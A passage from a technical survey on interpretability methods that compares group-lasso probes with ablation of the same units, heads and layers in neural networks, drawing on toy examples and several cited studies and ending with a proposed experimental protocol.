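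The guarantee for group knockoffs requires a linear model with Gaussian noise and at least as many examples as units. A probe on all head outputs of Llama-3.1-8B would need over 131,000 labelled examples, and a yes-or-no label doesn't have Gaussian noise. Group knockoffs are therefore more realistic for predicting a numerical property from a few dozen heads than for probing a whole model.

### Checks for a group-sparse probe

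Since neither method's assumptions fit network activations well, a researcher also needs to check the selected groups directly. The simplest check is to fit the probe on many half-samples and report how often it selects each group, along with the Jaccard similarity that random selections of the same size would give. If a group appears in only some of the fits, it helps to list the groups that replace it in the others.

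Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels shows what the procedure selects when the labels carry no signal. Cox and Rogers repeated their entire lasso analysis on 1,000 shuffles and counted a unit as reliable only if the real labels selected it in more networks than would be plausible by chance, given the shuffled results. λ has to be chosen again for each shuffle. This check exposes groups that are selected because of their size or scale, but not a false head that resembles a true one, since shuffling removes the signal from both.

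To test whether the grouping matters, the researcher randomly reassigns all units to groups of the same sizes, refits the probe, and compares its accuracy with the original probe's at the same number of selected groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random group of 128 units contains units from about 120 different heads. If the signal is confined to four heads, each random group contains on average half a unit from them, so the real heads should predict much better. If four random groups predict as well as the four selected heads, the information is spread widely, and the list of selected heads is weak evidence that those heads in particular matter.

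A related control refits the probe on four real heads drawn at random from the same layers as the selected ones. If the random heads do nearly as well, the result supports at most a claim about layers. Another useful check is to refit the probe without the selected heads, as Cox and Rogers did for brain regions. If accuracy drops only slightly, the selected heads are sufficient but replaceable.

None of these checks tests the third claim, because the true groups remain unknown. A researcher can come closer to testing it by keeping the real activations and making up labels that depend on known heads. For example, the researcher can pick four heads, compute labels from random weights on their units, and add noise until a probe is about as accurate as on the real property, then see which heads the group lasso selects. Repeating this for many choices of heads gives hit and false-alarm rates under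 the network's actual correlations. If the probe typically finds two of the four heads and selects three others, a list of five heads for the real property deserves about the same trust.

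## Do the selected groups match the units that ablation finds?

A group-sparse probe ranks groups by the readable information they add about a property. Ablation ranks them by how much the network's behaviour changes when a researcher removes them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, write this effect as

$$\Delta(M,A)=P(M\setminus A)-P(M),$$

where $M$ is the whole network, $M\setminus A$ is the network with component $A$ ablated, and $P$ is a measure of performance. The two rankings can differ even when the probe has found the true groups in the sense of the previous section.

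Readability and ablation agree only partly in the studies that compare them. These studies use lasso probes, separate probes for each group or simple statistical tests, so they are only indirect evidence about group-penalised probes.

### A toy network with three groups

Suppose that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and that a network has three groups of one unit each. Unit A always equals the label. Unit B equals the label on 90% of inputs and has the opposite sign on the rest. Unit C is always 2. The network computes the score

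$$s=0\cdot A+B+C-2$$

and answers $+1$ if $s>0$ and $-1$ otherwise. Since $C-2=0$, the score is just $B$, and the network is right 90% of the time.

The correlation with the label is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, so A enters the probe first. From then on, A's correlation with the residual stays at λ, the threshold for entry, and B's is 0.8λ, which is too small for B to enter. The probe therefore selects only A at every penalty strength below $\lambda_{\max}$. The table shows the network's accuracy after each kind of ablation.

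| Ablated group | Selected by the probe | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its value on another random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | no | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The probe favors A, which has no outgoing weight, while every kind of ablation identifies B. Zero-ablation also identifies C, although C contains no information about the input, because setting C to zero shifts the score by $-2$ and makes the network always output $-1$.

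Suppose we replace B with two identical copies, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and let the score be $B_1+B_2+C-2$. Setting either copy to its mean, which is zero, halves the score but preserves its sign, so accuracy stays at 90%. Setting both to their mean lowers accuracy to 50%. A researcher who ablates one group at a time would conclude that the copies matter as little as A does. If A weren't among the probe's inputs, the group lasso could select $B_1$ alone, and ablating $B_1$ wouldn't change accuracy even though the network uses it.

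Resampling gives a different result for the pair. If $B_1$ takes its value from another input, it contradicts $B_2$ half the time. When it does, the score is zero and the network's answer is no better than a guess, so overall accuracy falls to 70%. Resampling can add misleading information, while mean ablation only removes information.

### Choosing what to remove

Unit C illustrates a weakness of zero-ablation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) warns that a head may mainly add a constant, so that zeroing it does damage even if its output never depends on the input. In that study's small transformer, replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their means raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those heads contributed little that varied with the input.

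Mean ablation avoids this problem but can give a unit a value it never takes, such as 0 for unit B. Resampled values occur in the network, though perhaps not together with the other units' values. The two methods can mislead in different ways, so it makes sense to use both and look for groups on which they agree.

Ablating attention heads requires another choice, because a head can affect a later head's output directly or by changing where the later head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes full ablation, which removes both effects, from pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps the later heads' original attention patterns. A head that mainly affects where later heads attend can therefore look important under full ablation but unimportant under pattern-preserving ablation.

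The probe and the ablation also have to cover the same token positions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a probe's predicted effect with the measured effect of ablation for latents. Latents are features that an auxiliary network learns from a language model's activations. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change in 29% to 37% of the cases where zero-ablation had a clear effect, compared with 4% on Llama-3.1-8B. This was usually because the latent never fired at the final token, where the probe read it, but influenced the network from earlier tokens. In a further 11% to 24% of cases, the predicted and measured effects had opposite signs.

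Ablation can't rank layers when each group is a layer's whole hidden state. If a researcher replaces the whole hidden state after layer 10 with its mean at every token, the later layers get the same input for every text, so the output no longer depends on the text. The same happens at every other layer, so all the layers tie. Heads and layer updates don't have this problem, because the hidden state still contains what other components added.

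### Equal-sized groups in image networks

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison on real networks, using fixed groups but no group penalty. They studied four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For a given image class, such as "bookcase", they measured each unit's selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation on images of that class and on other images. They also measured its magnitude, which is its average activation on all images. They divided each layer's units into four equal parts by selectivity, and each part into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

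They then scored every cell in two ways. First they trained a linear probe on the cell's units to predict the class. Then they set all the cell's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes. They did this for 50 classes in seven layers of AlexNet, and for eight classes in the other networks.

Probe accuracy and ablation damage matched only weakly. Probes were most accurate on the cells with the most selective units, including units that respond less to the class than to other images. Ablation did the most damage in the cell whose units were both highly selective for the class and highly active. This held in all four networks when averaged over layers, although other cells also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The effect varied greatly between classes. Zeroing the most damaging cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed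 "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a bird, never fell more than 60. Hayne and colleagues show the match as coloured grids and don't report a correlation, so it is hard to say how weak it is.

Two features of the method probably contribute to the mismatch. The researchers measured the damage to each class on images of that class, where units that respond less to the class are already close to zero. Zeroing those units changes little, however well a probe can read the class from them. Zero-ablation also changes a highly active unit more than a less active one, so some of the apparent importance of magnitude may be the kind that unit C has. Mean ablation would have helped to separate that kind of importance from other kinds, but Hayne and colleagues didn't use it.

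### Is the effect on the network or on another probe?

An intervention can show what a network uses only if the researcher then measures the network's own behaviour. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) did not measure this in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. They joined the hidden states of all 12 BERT layers at the classification token, giving 9,216 units, and trained lasso probes to tell human-written text from the output of six language models. For each language model, they used 3,750 human-written and 3,750 generated texts and fitted the probe 15 times, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds.

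The selection was stable across fits. The average Jaccard similarity between fits ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets of the same size, and 45 to 62 units per model appeared in at least 80% of the fits. A probe restricted to those units reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe using all 9,216 units. The similarity figures somewhat overstate the stability, because any two fits shared about three quarters or more of their training texts and the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the most stable selection.

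Blicharz and Grunwald then edited the selected units in two ways. They replaced the units' values in a human text with those from an AI text on the same kind of subject, and vice versa. Separately, they replaced the values with their means. They measured the effects with a second, ridge-penalised probe that takes all 9,216 units as input.

| Edit to the selected units | Effect on the ridge probe | Same edit to random units |
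|---|---|---|
| AI values placed in human texts | 1.1% to 8.2% of predictions flip | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| Mean values, five of the six models | accuracy falls by 0.03 to 0.11 points | 0.00 to 0.02 points |
| Mean values, Cohere's model | accuracy falls by 1.06 points | 0.06 points |

The researchers conclude that the selected units can drive the detection of AI text, but that thousands of redundant units make them unnecessary. That conclusion is about the ridge probe. BERT itself doesn't classify texts as human or AI here, and the edits changed stored activations, so a change in layer 3 never reached layer 4. The effect of such an edit also follows directly from the probe's weights. If a set $S$ of units changes from $h$ to $h'$, the ridge probe's score changes by

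$$\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,(h'_j-h_j).$$

The experiment therefore measures how much of the ridge probe's weight falls on the units that the lasso selected. Ridge spreads its weight over near-duplicates, so the effect should be small. The formula also accounts for part of the gap between the two edits. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the overall mean is halfway between the two class means, so replacing a human text's values with AI values moves the score about twice as far, on average, as replacing them with the overall mean.

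### Single and joint ablation in vision-language models

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) did measure the network's own answers in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. They trained lasso probes to predict whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly, then set the units with the largest weights to zero. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, they used layer 31, where the probe kept 5% to 6% of the 4,096 units.

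| Ablation in LLaVA-1.5, layer 31 | Accuracy on all 200 questions | Accuracy on object-identification questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top unit only, set to an extreme value | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top five units together | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random units | 54.5% | 100.0% |

Ablating any one of the top five units changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, but ablating all five together had a larger effect. The redundant pair in the toy network showed the same pattern. The evidence is thin, because a two-point drop on 200 questions is a net loss of four answers, and the fall from 100% to 91.7% could mean one wrong answer out of 12 or four out of 48.

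The paper is also inconsistent about how much ablating single units lowers accuracy. A figure caption gives a mean drop of 30.1%, but the text gives 0.5 points and the table shows no change. The smaller values are more plausible, since ablating five units together lowered accuracy by only two points.

In two other models, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, ablating the top ten units lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 0.0 points. Mann and colleagues conclude that these models spread the relevant information widely, while LLaVA concentrates it. They state that this test used 100 questions, but a single pass through 100 questions can't produce PaliGemma's accuracy of 96.3%. Qwen2-VL started at 55.0%, far below the 87.4% the paper reports for it on yes-or-no questions about objects. If these were also yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was close to chance before the ablation and had little room to fall.

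Probes predicted answer correctness best for Qwen2-VL, with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Yet ablating Qwen2-VL's top units had no measurable effect, so a probe's accuracy did not indicate the effect of removing the units it relied on most.

### Stable selections and ablation

A stable selection doesn't predict a large effect on behaviour either. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they ran a t-test on every hidden-state unit, rather than training a probe, and kept the top 1%. Selections made from two halves of the sentences shared between 63% and 95% of their units.

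Setting the selected units to zero lowered the models' accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Mean ablation also did more harm to the models when applied to selected units than to random ones, so constants like unit C don't explain the result. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.9 in the Gemma model. Across phenomena, the stability of the selection was not significantly related to the size of the effect.

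A t-test scores each unit separately, so it selects all members of a set of near-duplicates, and ablating the selection removes them together. A lasso selects only one or two, so the others remain after ablation and can substitute for them. Lasso selections should therefore tend to have smaller ablation effects than their predictive value suggests. A group lasso should reduce this mismatch, but only when the duplicates share a group. No study described here tests this prediction directly.

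### Groups whose members back each other up

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead built groups from the network's behaviour. For ten million prompts, they estimated the influence of each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted next token. They linked neurons that were often influential on the same prompts and divided the resulting graph into communities. They then tested the communities on new prompts by zeroing their members and, separately, by zeroing only the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

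On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. One community has six neurons in six different layers and makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". To see how these neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues switched off all other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. They then removed each possible subset of the six in turn and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original next-token probabilities, which is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged.

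| Neurons removed from the community | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| The layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the most useful on its own. Keeping it and removing the other five gives a divergence of 0.68. But removing only that neuron does no harm, because the other five compensate for its loss. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

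The "an" community would be hard to find with the groups researchers usually choose. If each layer's 14,336 MLP neurons form a group, the community has one member in each of six groups. By the earlier calculation for a lone informative unit, each member would need a correlation about 120 times λ to enter a group lasso. Using the communities as groups would solve this, but comparing the probe with ablation would then be partly circular, because the communities come from estimates of influence on the output.

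Attention heads can also compensate for each other. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a test on four of the 16 heads in a transformer's first layer. Accuracy on the test task was 84.3% before any heads were zeroed. Zeroing the four heads one at a time lowered it by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, which add up to 36.6. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, while zeroing four other heads from the same layer barely changed it.

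The sum of the separate effects can also exceed the effect of ablating the units together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablates communities of heads, first whole and then in two parts, the five heads most active in continuing repeated text and the remaining heads. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of the whole community. This can happen when one part passes its result to the other, because removing either part breaks the same computation. A researcher therefore has to ablate a selected set as a whole to measure its effect.

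### What refitting the probe can reveal

If ablation has no effect, the network may not need the property, or the property may still be available elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, proposes checking this by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation, which takes little compute.

The paper gives an example in which a layer stores the label twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives $(0,y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the label perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it uses the second. The information is still in the layer in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

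Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers, on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), combining reorderings of three objects, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. Jiang then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, which came within two percentage points of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. On bracket depth, removing the direction reduced the transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

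To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction until no linear probe beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. This reversed the earlier conclusion and showed that the networks did depend on the readable information. On parity and on reorderings, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while removing random sets of directions of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

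This procedure also has limits. For bracket depth, a probe still scored above chance after the procedure had removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random dimensions was also very damaging. Removing 32 dimensions gave a clearer comparison, since the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when the dimensions were random. A network may also use information that a linear probe can't read. In one network trained on parity, a new probe was close to chance after the procedure had removed 23 directions, but the network still solved the task.

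Jiang's results also bear on grouping units by layer. In three pretrained models fine-tuned on bracket depth, the layer where the probe was most accurate was never the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most harm. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, but the damage was greatest four layers earlier. In the larger Pythia-410M, the gap was 13 layers. The size of the damage varied a lot between training runs. Because these experiments removed only one direction, they show which layers are sensitive to a small change, but not where the network needs the property.

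When a group-sparse probe selects a whole head, ablating that head removes everything it contributes, whatever weights the probe gave its units. This is an advantage over removing the probe's direction. Jiang points out that when a researcher fits a probe on standardised units and converts its direction back to the original scale, the direction can lean towards units that hardly vary, so removing it removes almost nothing.

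### A direct test

No published study appears to compare a group-penalised probe with ablation of the same groups. The closest is *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which, like the pruning studies described earlier, applies a group lasso to a network's own weights rather than to a probe. It prunes groups in order of their ablation scores, the absolute change in the loss when a group is removed.

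A direct test on Llama-3.1-8B could use the 1,024 attention heads as groups:

1. Choose a property that an observable behaviour depends on. For example, the probe could predict whether a sentence's subject is singular, and the behaviour could be the difference in log-probability between "is" and "are".
2. Fit the group lasso on many half-samples of one set of sentences, and record how often it selects each head. Also record each head's own entry point $\lambda_g$, since most heads have a weight of zero in the fitted probe and would otherwise tie.
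3. On other sentences, ablate every head separately, once with its mean and once with its value from another sentence.
4. Ablate the selected heads together, and then in smaller combinations.
5. Repeat step 4 with many random sets of heads of the same size.
6. Record the activations of the network with the selected heads ablated, and fit a new probe on them.

With 500 sentences, step 3 takes about a million runs of the network. If that is too many, *On the creation of narrow AI* suggests a gradient-based estimate that covers all groups in one calculation, although it can miss the effect of a large change. Another option is to ablate random sets of heads and fit a sparse regression that uses the list of removed heads to predict the damage. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses a lasso in this way as a baseline for choosing among 96 heads. The lasso's inputs are records of which heads the researcher removed,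 not activations, so it estimates ablation effects directly. It can still miss redundant pairs, because if each set contains 32 of 1,024 heads, only about one set in a thousand includes both heads of a given pair.

An absolute score, like the one used for pruning, ignores the sign of each effect, so it gives the same rank to a head that helps the behaviour and a head that suppresses it by the same amount. The probe doesn't distinguish these cases either, so a researcher should report the comparison both with and without signs.

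If the selection has five heads, there are only 31 combinations to test in step 4. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures all 31 for sets of five heads chosen by ablation. It also subtracts the greatest damage to any unrelated type of task from the damage to the target task, which guards against heads that the network needs for everything. Heads can be specific to one type of task. According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, disabling five of more than a thousand heads can destroy a model's ability to do mathematics while leaving its general knowledge and fluency intact.

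The random sets need the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Otherwise, a difference in ablation effect could reflect that some layers matter more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matched its control heads this way. The method fails for large selections, because when a set contains more than half of a layer's heads, the control has to reuse some of them. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, one community contained 443 of a model's 1,024 heads, and 222 of those were also in its matched control.

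For short lists, chance agreement is low. If the probe and the single ablations each pick five of 1,024 heads at random, the expected overlap is 0.02 heads, so even one shared head would be notable. Low overlap is harder to interpret, since single ablations miss redundant heads. The joint ablation and the new probe help to distinguish the possible explanations:

| Behaviour after ablating the selected heads | New probe | Interpretation |
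|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | fails | The network probably needs the property from these heads, if unrelated tasks are unharmed |
| Gets worse | recovers | The network needs something in these heads, but the property is still readable elsewhere |
| Unchanged | recovers | Other heads may supply the property, or the network may not use it |
| Unchanged | fails | The network doesn't need the property in a form that a linear probe can read from its heads |

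The third result is likely to be common, because attention heads predict one another well. A researcher can then continue as Jiang did, but with whole heads instead of directions. They also ablate the heads that the new probe selects, fit another probe, and repeat until the behaviour gets worse or no probe beats chance. Each round needs to be compared with ablating its own random sets of heads of the same total size, because removing enough heads will damage any behaviour.
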